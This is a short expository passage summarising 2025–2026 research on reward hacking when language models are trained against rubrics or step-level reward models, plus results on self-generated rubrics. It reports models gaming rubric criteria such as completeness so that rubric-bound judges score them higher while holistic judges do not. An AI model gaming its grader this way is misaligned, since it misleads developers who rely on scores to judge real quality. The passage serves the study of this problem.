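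There is no easy way to check the overall quality of essays, summaries, advice and research plans, so developers often grade them against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges don't prevent reward hacking if the rubric omits important faults. Judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the original model's. The gains were mostly in criteria that reward including something, such as completeness. Grading each step of the reasoning isn't a dependable remedy either. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models for individual steps can be subject to severe reward hacking, possibly because they have too few reliable labels to learn from.

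*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A model proposed its own criteria for good reasoning, and training rewarded only reasoning that met them, not correct answers. The model's reasoning improved steadily, while a control trained with random rewards didn't improve and suddenly got worse at around 200 steps. The criteria therefore carried useful information. But Rentschler and Roberts' model also improved steadily before it collapsed, so steady improvement doesn't rule out a later collapse.
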